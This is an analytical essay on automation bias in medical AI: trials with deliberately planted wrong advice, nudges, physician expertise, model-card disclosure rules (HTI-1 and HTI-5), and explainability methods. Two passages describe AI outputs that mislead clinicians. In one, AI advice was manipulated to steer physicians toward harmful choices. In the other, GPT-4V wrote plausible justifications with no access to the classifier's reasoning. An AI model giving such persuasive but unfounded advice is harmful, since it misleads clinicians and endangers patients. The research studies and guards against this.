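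Even a large N − W does not prove automation bias, since the physician who reasonably switched from drug A to drug B also did worse because of wrong advice. Researchers also need to show that the physicians could have discovered the error. They can include in the case a fact that contradicts the advice, confirm that unaided physicians notice it, and record whether the physicians who received the advice looked for that fact.

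### The trial of trained physicians in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial on diagnosis rather than treatment, which ran from June to August 2025. The 44 participants had all completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 physicians, the recommendations were free of errors. For the other 22, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from then scored its possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next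 steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The adjusted differences are larger than the raw differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points because they come from a statistical model. Both confidence intervals exclude zero by a wide margin, so chance is unlikely to explain the results, even with only 44 physicians.

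The effect on a physician who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages. If the inserted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted difference between the groups in those cases was about 23 points. The averages also include physicians who did not see ChatGPT's advice, since only about 70% of each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

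The trial had no group without advice, so the gap combines the harm of wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. Assuming the six cases were equally difficult, physicians scored about 62% in cases with wrong advice and 85% in cases with correct advice, a difference of 23 points. Harm would account for about 18 of those points if physicians without advice would have scored 80%, but only about three if they would have scored 65%.

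An earlier Pakistani trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to an LLM improved the reasoning of 60 trained physicians. A score from that trial would be a weak substitute for the missing group's score, because nobody randomised physicians between the two trials.

The paper concludes that the errors worsened performance "by inducing automation bias". This goes further than the comparison allows. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on technological suggestions, which would cover any over-reliance, reasonable or not. If the term covers only unreasonable over-reliance, it may not fit physicians who weighed the advice sensibly but were unlucky, or who did not know enough to reject it. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make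 physicians immune to wrong advice, but it had no untrained group, so it does not show that the training was useless.

### A traffic light for wrong advice

A follow-up trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026), tested behavioural nudges as a remedy. It randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, who all diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw the recommendations without the nudges.

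The other group also saw a nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. The nudge showed physicians how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, to set their expectations. It also gave each recommendation its own accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. The rating averaged the assessments of three LLMs from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

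The benefit could be quite small, given the lower end of that interval. The trial's recruitment page on DecenTrialz, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, lists a target of 50 physicians, and the researchers enrolled 72. Enrolling more is harmless if they decided to without looking at the results, but it is a reason to want a second trial.

The 7.6 points combine the nudge's effect where the advice was wrong with its effect where the advice was correct, and these could differ greatly. With three cases of each, the average would be 7.6 if the nudge raised scores by 15.2 points where the advice was wrong and changed nothing where it was right. It would also be 7.6 if the nudge raised scores by 19.2 points where the advice was wrong but lowered them by 4 where it was right, because physicians became too suspicious. In a hospital where one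 recommendation in ten is wrong, the first pattern would give an average gain of about 1.5 points and the second an average loss of about 1.7. The preprint's abstract reports only the combined effect, which is not enough to decide whether a hospital should adopt the nudge.

Physicians who improve after a warning could presumably have spotted at least some of the errors without it, which would suggest automation bias more than ignorance. But the traffic light also gave them the opinion of three more LLMs. A physician who rejected a recommendation because the light was red may have relied on those LLMs instead of examining the case more closely. The trial also tested the two parts of the nudge together. The benchmark figure presumably overstated how reliable the advice was, since the researchers had made half of it wrong, so the lights may account for most of the improvement. Testing each part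 separately would show whether they do.

The light can be wrong in either direction. A red light on sound advice may lead a physician to reject it. A green light on unsound advice is probably worse, because she may check less than she would have with no light at all. Suppose that 100 recommendations are wrong and that a physician without the light catches 50. With the light, she examines flagged recommendations closely and catches 90% of the errors among them, but relaxes over the rest and catches only 10%. If the light flags f of the 100 errors, she catches

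0.9f + 0.1(100 − f) = 10 + 0.8f.

If the light flags 80 errors, she catches 74, many more than before. If it flags 40, she catches 42, fewer than she would without it. The light helps her only if it flags more than half of the errors.

Whether it would do so in practice depends on where the errors come from. The researchers inserted theirs into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three LLMs had no reason to make the same mistakes. An error that ChatGPT makes by itself may come from something misleading in the case or in medical writing, and other LLMs may well share it. Using different families of LLM reduces this risk but does not remove it. Before relying on such a light, a hospital would need to know how many naturally occurring errors it marks green.

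Other proposed remedies include explaining the recommendation and withholding it until the physician has given her own answer.

### Harmful advice and imperfect advice in intensive care

*Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, by Hudes, describes an experiment that found a much larger effect, reported in a 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. Researchers gave 225 physicians written cases from neurocritical care, which is intensive care for conditions such as strokes and severe head injuries, with AI advice attached. Some of the advice was designed to favour a harmful choice. In the decisions it targeted, physicians made a harmful choice 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice did not steer them towards harm.

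Comparing misleading advice with aligned advice still mixes the harm done by the first with the lost benefit of the second, but the gap here is so large that separating the two matters less. Even if unaided physicians had made harmful choices in a quarter of these decisions, the misleading advice would have roughly doubled that rate.

Only two of the 225 physicians detected that someone had manipulated the advice, although physicians avoided the harmful choice in about half of the targeted decisions. Some may have rejected a bad recommendation but thought it was an isolated error, which would give them no particular reason to check the next one more carefully.

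Physicians did much better in a sepsis experiment that used imperfect advice from an actual model. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first tested an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations were better overall than the original clinicians' decisions but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to make six complex treatment decisions with advice from the system.

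Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions. Always following the recommendations would have led to the optimal treatment in 31.8%. The AI's advice was therefore not optimal in 68.2% of decisions, and the physicians must have chosen the optimal treatment despite poor advice in at least 24.5% of all decisions, which is more than a third of the decisions with poor advice. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice, which leaves more of the reasoning to them, chose the optimal treatment in only 42.9% of decisions.

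This is strong evidence against the idea that physicians simply do what an AI recommends. But physicians can do better than the AI and still do worse than they would have without it. If unaided physicians had chosen optimally in 65% of these decisions, for example, 56.3% would be a sign that the AI had made their decisions worse. Sivaraman and colleagues also compared physicians' plans with those of unaided clinicians, distinguishing treatments that the AI had mentioned, neighbouring treatments on a grid, and all others. This can reveal an influence that a count of accepted recommendations would miss, such as when a physician changes the recommended dose but stays close to it.

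The results of the two intensive-care experiments are compatible. The neurocritical-care researchers designed their misleading advice to lead physicians to a harmful choice, whereas the sepsis model was not designed to mislead, and some of its poor advice may have been easier to recognise. The experiments also used different measures of error, because a treatment can fall short of the best without being harmful. Critical care physicians treat sepsis often and are used to disagreeing about it, which probably made them more willing to depart from a recommendation. A hospital cannot assume that its own physicians would err at either rate.

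### Planted errors and real ones

In both automation-bias trials in Pakistan, the researchers planted errors in half of the recommendations they gave to one group of physicians. Few physicians would keep using a system that was wrong that often, so the trials may exaggerate the danger. But errors may not be rare in real use either. PPC Land's headline figure is that medical models made severe errors in 22% of cases.

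The objection is right about average performance. In the first Pakistani trial, physicians' performance was about 23 points lower with wrong advice than with correct advice. If 22% of recommendations were wrong and each had the same effect, average performance would be about five points lower than if all were correct. If 5% were wrong, it would be about one point lower. Correct advice helps in all the other cases, so physicians could still do better with the system than without it.

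How many errors they can tolerate depends on the unaided score that the trial did not measure. Let B be the benefit of correct advice, H the harm of wrong advice, and e the share of advice that is wrong. The system improves the average score if

(1 − e)B > eH, or e < B / (B + H).

If physicians would have scored 80% unaided, B is about 5 and H about 18, and the system helps only while fewer than roughly 21% of its recommendations are wrong. If they would have scored 65%, B is about 20 and H about 3, and the system helps until about 86% are wrong. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the case for the system depends on how accurate physicians are alone. They don't account for the severity of each mistake.

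Making errors more common in an experiment than in practice can change how physicians respond to each one, and the effect could go either way. A physician who finds two glaring errors in the first three cases will probably be suspicious of the fourth. On a ward where the program makes one mistake a month, she has much less reason to expect an error, so a higher proportion may get through than in the experiment.

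However, planting errors can make reasonable trust look like bias. The physician who was 70% sure of drug A should switch to drug B if the program is right 90% of the time, but should keep A if it is right only 50% of the time. If researchers lower the program's accuracy from 90% to 50% without telling her, she will follow bad advice for reasons that would serve her well in ordinary use. Researchers could limit this problem by using a realistic error rate, but they would need many more cases to observe enough errors.

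Researchers would also need to plant realistic errors. Inserting a wrong diagnosis into an otherwise good answer tests for errors of commission, but the Stanford figures suggest that most severe harm comes from what models leave out. To test for errors of omission, researchers could delete a necessary treatment from a correct recommendation and compare how often physicians still prescribe it with how often physicians who saw no recommendation do.

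## What the physician has to know

A physician free of automation bias still needs to know enough about the disease and its treatments, the patient, and the AI system to recognise bad advice. Each of these three kinds of knowledge protects against different errors.

A physician who knows the medicine can catch advice that would be wrong for almost anyone with the condition, such as two drugs that are dangerous together. Knowing the patient lets her catch advice that suits most people but not him, perhaps because he has fallen twice this month or has decided against further treatment. Knowing the AI system helps most when the advice looks sensible, because she can then judge how likely it is to be wrong anyway and which of its inputs or assumptions to check.

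The physician often needs two kinds of knowledge at once. For example, to decide whether this morning's blood result should change the recommended dose, she has to know whether the program has already used that result.

### One recommendation and six reasons for doubt

In an invented case, an 84-year-old man is in hospital with pneumonia. He also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause a stroke by letting clots form in the heart. A program in the hospital's record system recommends the full dose of a blood thinner that leaves the body through the kidneys. Many patients with atrial fibrillation take that dose, so the recommendation looks ordinary.

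| What bears on the decision | What the physician knows about the program | Why she might doubt the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The developers designed it for stable outpatients | The man is acutely ill and changes from day to day |
| Training population | Few patients in the training records were over 80 | The program learned little about bleeding at his age |
| Missing or outdated inputs | It uses the latest kidney result on file, which is six weeks old | His illness may have damaged his kidneys since, so the drug could build up |
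| Outcome it optimises | It weighs strokes against bleeds that need a transfusion | He says he would stop any drug that gave him nosebleeds, which the program does not count |
| Tested performance in similar patients | Patients with weak kidneys had twice as many serious bleeds as it predicted | It may underestimate his risk by as much |
| Known systematic errors | It estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and overestimates it in people with little muscle | He is very thin, so even a new result may be too reassuring |

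She can settle some of these doubts quickly. She can order a new blood test to replace the old kidney result, then run the program again. For the creatinine problem, she needs a test that depends less on muscle. She can talk to the man about nosebleeds. The shortage of patients over 80 is harder to deal with, because she can't tell from it whether the dose is too high or too low. She may not have treated many 84-year-olds with this combination of illnesses either.

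Three of the six doubts concern his kidneys and point towards a lower dose. But they overlap, so a physician who cut the dose once for each would leave him poorly protected against a stroke.

Even a large error in the program's prediction may not change the right decision. Suppose that 6 in 100 patients like him would have a stroke in the next year without the drug, and that the drug would prevent 4 of those strokes. The program predicts 2.5 extra serious bleeds per 100 patients, so if a stroke and a bleed are equally bad, the drug does more good than harm. If the true figure is twice the prediction, the drug causes 5 bleeds and does more harm than good. But if a stroke is one and a half times as bad as a bleed, preventing 4 strokes is worth as much as preventing 6 bleeds, and the drug is still the better choice. The physician therefore needs to know roughly how large the error is and how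 bad the patient considers a stroke compared with a bleed.

### Whether expertise protects

Because specialists know the disease best, they might also be the best at catching bad AI advice. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of what affects clinicians' work with AI, each with at least 30 participants. The evidence is mostly diagnostic. Twenty-nine studies used images or video, four used electrocardiograms, and 12 used written cases. The studies defined "expert" differently, usually by more years of experience or a higher level of training.

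Eleven of the studies examined whether expertise affected how clinicians used the advice. In four, experts agreed with the AI less often than novices did. The other seven showed no clear relationship. One of those seven was the experiment in which Nagendran and colleagues showed dosing advice to intensive-care doctors, so the effect of expertise is uncertain for treatment advice too.

Expertise may still make a difference despite the count of seven against four, because a small study can easily miss a real effect and agreement with an AI system is an ambiguous measure. Suppose there are two possible treatments, the program picks the right one in 80% of cases, and its errors are unrelated to the physicians'. A specialist who is right 90% of the time will agree with the program in 74% of cases without reading its advice, and a junior doctor who is right 60% of the time will agree with it in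 56%. If the two agree with the program equally often in a study, the specialist is probably following it less.

Expertise seems to give some protection against wrong advice. Two studies in the review reported that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow it, and a third, a pilot study of general practitioners, found that those with more confidence in themselves were less susceptible. But Jackson and colleagues warn that clinicians at every level of experience may fail to recognise incorrect advice.

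The same independence can make a specialist reject good advice. In the example with two treatments, suppose the junior doctor accepts the program's choice in 80% of disagreements with it and the specialist in 20%, and neither can tell good advice from bad. The results over 1,000 cases are as follows.

| | Junior doctor | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the program | 600 | 900 |
| Bad recommendations accepted when the physician's own answer was right | 96 of 120 | 36 of 180 |
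| Good recommendations rejected when the physician's own answer was wrong | 64 of 320 | 64 of 80 |
| Right with the program | 760 | 880 |

The specialist over-relies on the program much less often than the junior doctor and under-relies on it much more often, as a proportion of her opportunities for each. With the program, the junior doctor makes 160 more right decisions and the specialist makes 20 fewer, so the specialist would do better to ignore it. Jackson and colleagues quote similar advice from Tschandl's study of skin cancer, that experts who are very confident of their first diagnosis should disregard the AI or not use it.

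That advice holds only while the specialist is better than the program and her confidence matches her accuracy. Suppose a new version is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. If she still accepts 20% of its choices when they disagree, she gets 910 cases right, but she would get 950 right by always accepting its choice. She could not detect this change from her knowledge of the disease.

Published results on performance are mixed, as this example would suggest. Nine studies in the review found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. A hospital therefore can't use seniority to decide who needs protection from a program's errors.

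### General AI literacy and knowledge of one tool

General AI literacy is knowledge that applies to many systems, such as that an LLM can invent a reference, or that a model often does worse on patients unlike those in its training data. Knowledge of how one tool fails is much narrower. It might be the single fact that a particular dosing program overestimates kidney function in thin people.

When time is short, knowing where the program tends to err can help a physician more than knowing that AI is fallible. Suppose that the program makes ten mistakes in 100 recommendations, and that seven of them are among the 15 patients with little muscle. A physician who knows this and has time to check 15 recommendations thoroughly will find seven mistakes. One who knows only that AI is fallible and picks 15 at random will find one or two on average. A general warning may also make her reject more recommendations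 of every kind, including good ones, whereas the specific warning focuses her suspicion on the patients with the most errors. But it may also make her less careful with the other 85 patients, who account for three mistakes.

There is little evidence on teaching physicians about AI, and most of it concerns general knowledge. Physicians in the Pakistani trial could still be misled by planted errors after 20 hours of training. In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, education did not change mental health professionals' trust in a system for suicide prevention. In another, on choosing antidepressants, clinicians who were more familiar with AI rated the software as more useful, but Jackson and colleagues report that knowledge of AI worsened performance. This is one of the few findings about treatment, but it is weak evidence that teaching clinicians about AI would do harm, because those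 who already know about it may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

The review's closest evidence on the effect of knowing about a particular tool comes from a study of 35 clinicians grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Telling them how well the AI performed increased their trust in it. But an overall performance figure does not show which tumours the AI gets wrong, so the study does not establish whether knowing a tool's specific faults helps.

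Researchers could test such teaching directly by telling one group of physicians about a fault in an AI program, then giving them and an untaught group cases with and without the fault. The teaching works if the taught physicians override the program more often than the untaught group when the fault is present, and equally often when it is absent. Radiotherapy suits this teaching well because an instructor can collect examples of the tumour outlines that a program typically draws badly.

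Physicians may also get to know a tool by using it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. They concluded that explanations matter most for establishing trust at the start, and less as users become familiar with a tool and learn how useful it is. However, none of the 14 had used AI-driven decision support at work, so this finding largely reflects their expectations. Familiarity can also mislead, because a physician who has used a program for a year without hearing about its mistakes may still know little about its faults.

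Knowledge of a fault also goes out of date. If the developers correct the kidney estimate in an update and don't tell anyone, a physician who knew about the fault will keep lowering the recommended doses for thin patients, even though those doses are now correct.

### What a model card contains

Most of the facts in the blood-thinner example have to come from the developers or from local testing, because a physician could not work them out from the recommendation. A model card is a standard summary of a model's purpose, data and test results. The California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to nutrition labels.

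American physicians gained access to something similar in January 2025 under HTI-1, a rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that sets certification requirements for health record software. Developers of certified software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's blog essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and population, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, including unfairness and unreliability. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the two duties together the closest the United States had come to requiring model cards.

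In the case of the 84-year-old, a good card would have shown the physician that the program was for outpatients and that few patients in the training data were his age. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists out-of-scope uses and descriptions of training and test data among the attributes. A card might also have included the poor results in patients with weak kidneys, if anyone had tested for them. For some attributes, though, the software could mark the information as unavailable, as Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* explains. No card could have shown her that his kidney result was six weeks old, because a card describes the model. The date of an input therefore has to appear beside the recommendation.

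The funding attribute can suggest which way a tool is likely to err. Nonalgorithmic gives an example from insurance, where Medicare is testing AI that screens requests to pay for care. The vendors' pay depends partly on the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, so reviewers reversed more than half of the AI's refusals. This does not prove that the payments caused the refusals, but a reviewer who knew about the payments would have good reason to check refusals more carefully than approvals.

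ONC once advised physicians, in *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), to go to their hospital's leaders and software developers and demand, "show me the source attributes!" The rule required plain language, but it let developers put the text behind a click or a link instead of directly on the screen. A physician with a few minutes for each patient is unlikely to follow a link and search 31 entries for the one that matters.

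### The withdrawal of the US disclosure rule

ONC has now decided to drop the requirement in a new rule, HTI-5, which it published on 28 October 2026 and which takes effect on 28 December. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes every source-attribute requirement, for both predictive tools and tools based on published evidence, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

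ONC's main argument about physicians is that few of them used the cards. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change in December 2025. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* traces the claim about low use to developers, who told ONC that most clinical users did not engage with them. The developers were also paying to comply, but they are probably right that few physicians opened the cards during care, given where the cards were.

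But how often physicians open a card during care is a poor measure of its value. A physician who reads once that a program is unsuitable for inpatients can apply this to hundreds of patients without opening the card again. Nonalgorithmic, repeating a point from the public comments, argues that the main readers were always a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. If such a team reads the card and rejects a program because its developers never tested it on older people, the card has protected patients even if their physicians never read it.

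Before the decision, the American Hospital Association made a similar case and asked ONC to keep the requirements as they were, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Hospitals and clinicians also objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI themselves, as Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. ONC has left open the possibility of returning to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

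HTI-5 still allows model cards, but from 28 December a hospital that wants the information in them will mostly have to secure it by contract. The Food and Drug Administration reviews some clinical software as medical devices, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools inside health records fall outside that review. A large hospital group can probably insist on disclosure when it buys a program, but a small rural hospital may have to take what the developer offers, and its physicians would then know less about the same program.

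A physician doesn't need all 31 attributes to treat the man with pneumonia. Two lines beside the dose would help her more, one giving the date of his kidney result and the other warning that the developers had hardly tested the program on people over 80. HTI-1 required software to let selected users record and change source attributes, so hospital staff could add what they had learned about a tool's faults. HTI-5 removes that requirement too.

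## What an explanation can and cannot do

An explanation is information shown with a recommendation to indicate why the program made it or what supports it. The date of the kidney result shows the physician what information the program had about the 84-year-old, but not why it recommended the full dose of the blood thinner over a reduced one. A list of the inputs that influenced the recommendation indicates why the program made it, but the list can be accurate when the dose is wrong. A trial in which the full dose prevented strokes supports the recommendation, even if the program never used the trial.

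### Seven explanations of one dose

The table shows seven ways of explaining the same recommendation, with invented details.

| Kind of explanation | What the physician might see beside "full dose" |
|---|---|
| Feature importance | Atrial fibrillation +30, age +12, high blood pressure +6, kidney function −3 |
| Similar past patients | Of the 50 most similar patients on file, 38 took the full dose. One of the 38 had a stroke and two bled seriously |
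| Counterfactual | The program would have recommended the reduced dose if his kidney function had been below 50 |
| Predicted outcomes under alternatives | Without the drug, 6 strokes a year per 100 such patients. With the full dose, 2 strokes and 2.5 extra serious bleeds |
| Uncertainty | Extra serious bleeds: 2.5 per 100, but anything from 1 to 6 is plausible |
| Trial evidence | In a trial of 14,000 outpatients, the full dose prevented two-thirds of strokes |
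| LLM prose | His age and irregular heartbeat put him at high risk of a stroke, and his kidneys are working well enough for the full dose |

Feature importance divides the credit for an output among the inputs. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, describe SHAP, probably the most widely used method. It splits a patient's score into contributions that add up:

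patient's score = average score + sum of the contributions.

If the average patient scores 40 out of 100 for the full dose, this man scores 40 + 30 + 12 + 6 − 3 = 85. SHAP calculates each feature's contribution by measuring how much the score changes when it adds the patient's value for that feature, then averaging the change over all possible orders of adding the features. The +12 for age means that his age raised the program's score for the full dose, not that the drug works better in old people. For images, the usual equivalent is a heat map, which colours the regions that most influenced the output.

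The outcomes of similar past patients may not show whether the full dose helped, because the 38 who took it may have been fitter than the 12 who did not. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (Metta, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes software that generates artificial pictures of skin lesions, some that the classifier labels like the patient's and some that it labels differently. These pictures can show a physician which features the classifier uses, but they give no evidence about treatment because they don't come from real patients with known outcomes.

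A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the AI's advice. If the man's kidney function was 55 six weeks ago, the physician can see that a modest decline since then would have led the AI to recommend the reduced dose.

Predicted outcomes for each option let the patient compare the risk of a stroke with the risk of a bleed. In radiotherapy, the predictions can be curves that plot tumour control and harm against dose. Predictions are only as good as the program's estimate of what each choice causes, which is hard to establish from records. The program can give an uncertainty for any of these estimates or for the recommendation itself. When the uncertainty is for the recommendation, the physician needs to know what the figure refers to. A figure of "85% confident" in the full dose may mean only that 85% of doctors in the training data would have given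 it.

An explanation written by an LLM can include any of the other kinds of explanation. The sentence in the table combines two contributions to the program's score with a claim about the man's kidneys, but it doesn't give the date of the test result behind that claim.

### Faithful, plausible and useful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the advice. MYCIN's explanations were faithful because the program translated its own steps into English. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that checks images for a set of recognised warning signs. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two, so the signs it reports are the ones it used.

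Most modern systems need a separate method to explain their predictions, and that method can get the explanation wrong. Bergomi and colleagues checked two such methods on 50 predictions about whether patients with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed. The answers implied by SHAP's explanations matched the underlying model's in all 50 cases, and those from a method that builds a small decision tree matched in 48. This doesn't show that the explanations reached those answers for the same reasons as the model. A tree could reach "full dose" through the man's heart rhythm when the program had reached it through his age.

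An explanation written by an LLM can reflect even less of the computation behind a recommendation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an image classifier made each diagnosis and a separate model, GPT-4V, wrote a justification. When the classifier mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's justification was that the mole's two halves differed in shape. Asymmetry is a real warning sign, and the mole may well have been uneven, but GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's computation.

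That explanation was plausible: it sounded right. Plausibility depends on what the physician already believes, so it can conflict with faithfulness. Nagendran and colleagues showed dosing advice to intensive-care doctors, several of whom complained that the variables in its explanations made no physiological sense. If the advice was bad, this was a useful warning. But a program may find a real pattern that no physician has noticed, and a faithful explanation of it would look just as strange. A physician who rejects advice whenever its explanation is implausible may therefore miss some of the program's best advice.

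An explanation is useful if it helps the physician tell good advice from bad. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this because it also depends on how much of the advice is sound. Suppose that 80 of 100 recommendations are sound, and that a physician follows 70% of the sound ones and 50% of the unsound ones. She handles 66 correctly, following 56 sound recommendations and rejecting 10 unsound ones. If a merely persuasive explanation makes her follow 85% of the sound ones and 65% of the unsound ones, the total rises to 75 (68 + 7). If a useful explanation leaves her following 70% of the sound ones but only 30% of the unsound ones, the total rises only to 70 (56 + 14). Had half of the recommendations been unsound, the total would have been 60 with no explanation, 60 with the persuasive one and 70 with the useful one.

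Xu and colleagues found this kind of persuasion in 623 laypeople who tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The classifier correctly classified 10 of the 12 images each person saw.

| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
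| Prediction with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction with LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanation with the best average result also did the most damage when the classifier was wrong. Bergomi and colleagues use the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation can create.

### The dispute over explainability

Explanations are attractive because they could settle a disagreement whether the physician or the program made the mistake. If the physician wants to give the man the reduced dose and the program recommends the full one, without an explanation she can only choose between them, perhaps by comparing her track record with the program's. With an explanation, she may discover that the program relied on an old kidney result, and then she should keep to her own dose. Or she may discover that it took into account a small stroke ten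 years ago that she had missed in the notes, and then she may need to change her mind.

Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare AI with laboratory tests. Physicians know which chemical reactions a blood test relies on, but nobody can explain why a particular patient's sample gave the reading it did. Amann and colleagues call a general account of how a system reaches its conclusions first-level explainability. Second-level explainability identifies the features that mattered for an individual prediction, so that a physician can look for signs that the prediction is false. AI could therefore explain individual results in a way that laboratory tests cannot. Amann and colleagues think the first level may be enough for some uses, but that riskier uses will often need both.

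The best example Amann and colleagues give shows how an explanation could help developers find a flaw in a model. A model at Mount Sinai hospital in New York seemed to identify high-risk patients from their X-rays, but it performed far worse at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients. An explanation method that showed which parts of the data the model used could have exposed this before anyone relied on the predictions. Amann and colleagues also give legal reasons why physicians should be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and they conclude that omitting explainability threatens core ethical values in medicine.

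One reply is that validated performance matters more than an explanation. The laboratory comparison supports this too. Physicians act on potassium results every day without an explanation of the individual reading, and they trust the results because laboratories have checked the test against known samples. Physicians also prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. On this view, a hospital should focus on testing the program in patients like its own, and an explanation is no substitute for that testing. The Mount Sinai model failed as soon as people tried it elsewhere, so outside testing would also have caught the fault.

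Another reply is that present methods are poor at explaining single decisions. Amann and colleagues accept that an approximate explanation will generally be less accurate than one built into the model. Even an accurate explanation may give a physician little information. A heat map that highlights the lower left lung shows her where the program found something, but not what it found or why that pointed to pneumonia. She is likely to fill in a reason that makes sense to her.

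Rudin, a computer scientist whose work Amann and colleagues discuss, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read directly. Critics usually object that simple models are less accurate, and Rudin answers that this trade-off often comes from poor modelling. Amann and colleagues are not fully convinced, and point out that developers prefer complex models.

Validation cannot rule out a mistake with one patient, such as a dose based on an old kidney result. But the physician can catch that error by checking the date of the result, without needing an explanation of the program's reasoning. The two sides therefore disagree most about explanations of that reasoning, and much of the disagreement is empirical. Even imperfect explanations are worth having if they help physicians reject wrong advice.

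Many studies never test wrong advice, so they cannot show whether explanations help physicians recognize it. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, a diagnostic study, used only cases in which the advice was correct. Any explanation that made people more likely to follow the advice would therefore have improved their accuracy.

### Explained doses in intensive care

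The larger of Nagendran's two experiments measured how much AI advice with an explanation changes the doses doctors choose. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors completed 16 trials on a computer, with cases drawn from 24 patients with sepsis. In each trial, the doctor chose a rate of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor. Every doctor saw different patients under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's recommendation, and that recommendation with a simple feature-importance explanation.

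| Information shown | Average change in fluid (ml/h) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to what doctors without extra information prescribed for the same patients. For both drugs, the changes were statistically significant when doctors saw the AI's advice, with or without an explanation, but not when they saw other doctors' doses. The comparison with colleagues is loose because the colleagues' doses were real and often differed from the AI's. The explanation made almost no difference to how much the doses changed.

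This is good evidence that the explanation was not persuasive, but much weaker evidence that it was useless. The average change could stay at about 90 if the explanation led doctors to follow sound advice more and unsound advice less, or if they never looked at it. To tell these apart, the researchers would have needed to know which doses were right, and nobody knows that for sepsis. The figures also include changes in either direction, so they measure how much doctors changed the doses, not how closely they followed the AI.

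The doctors found the explanations of little use. On a scale from 1 to 5, those still in training rated their usefulness at 2.22 on average and the senior doctors at 1.97. Doctors who called the explanations useful prescribed no closer to the explained recommendations than doctors who called them useless. Developers will therefore learn little about how an explanation affects prescribing by asking physicians whether they like it.

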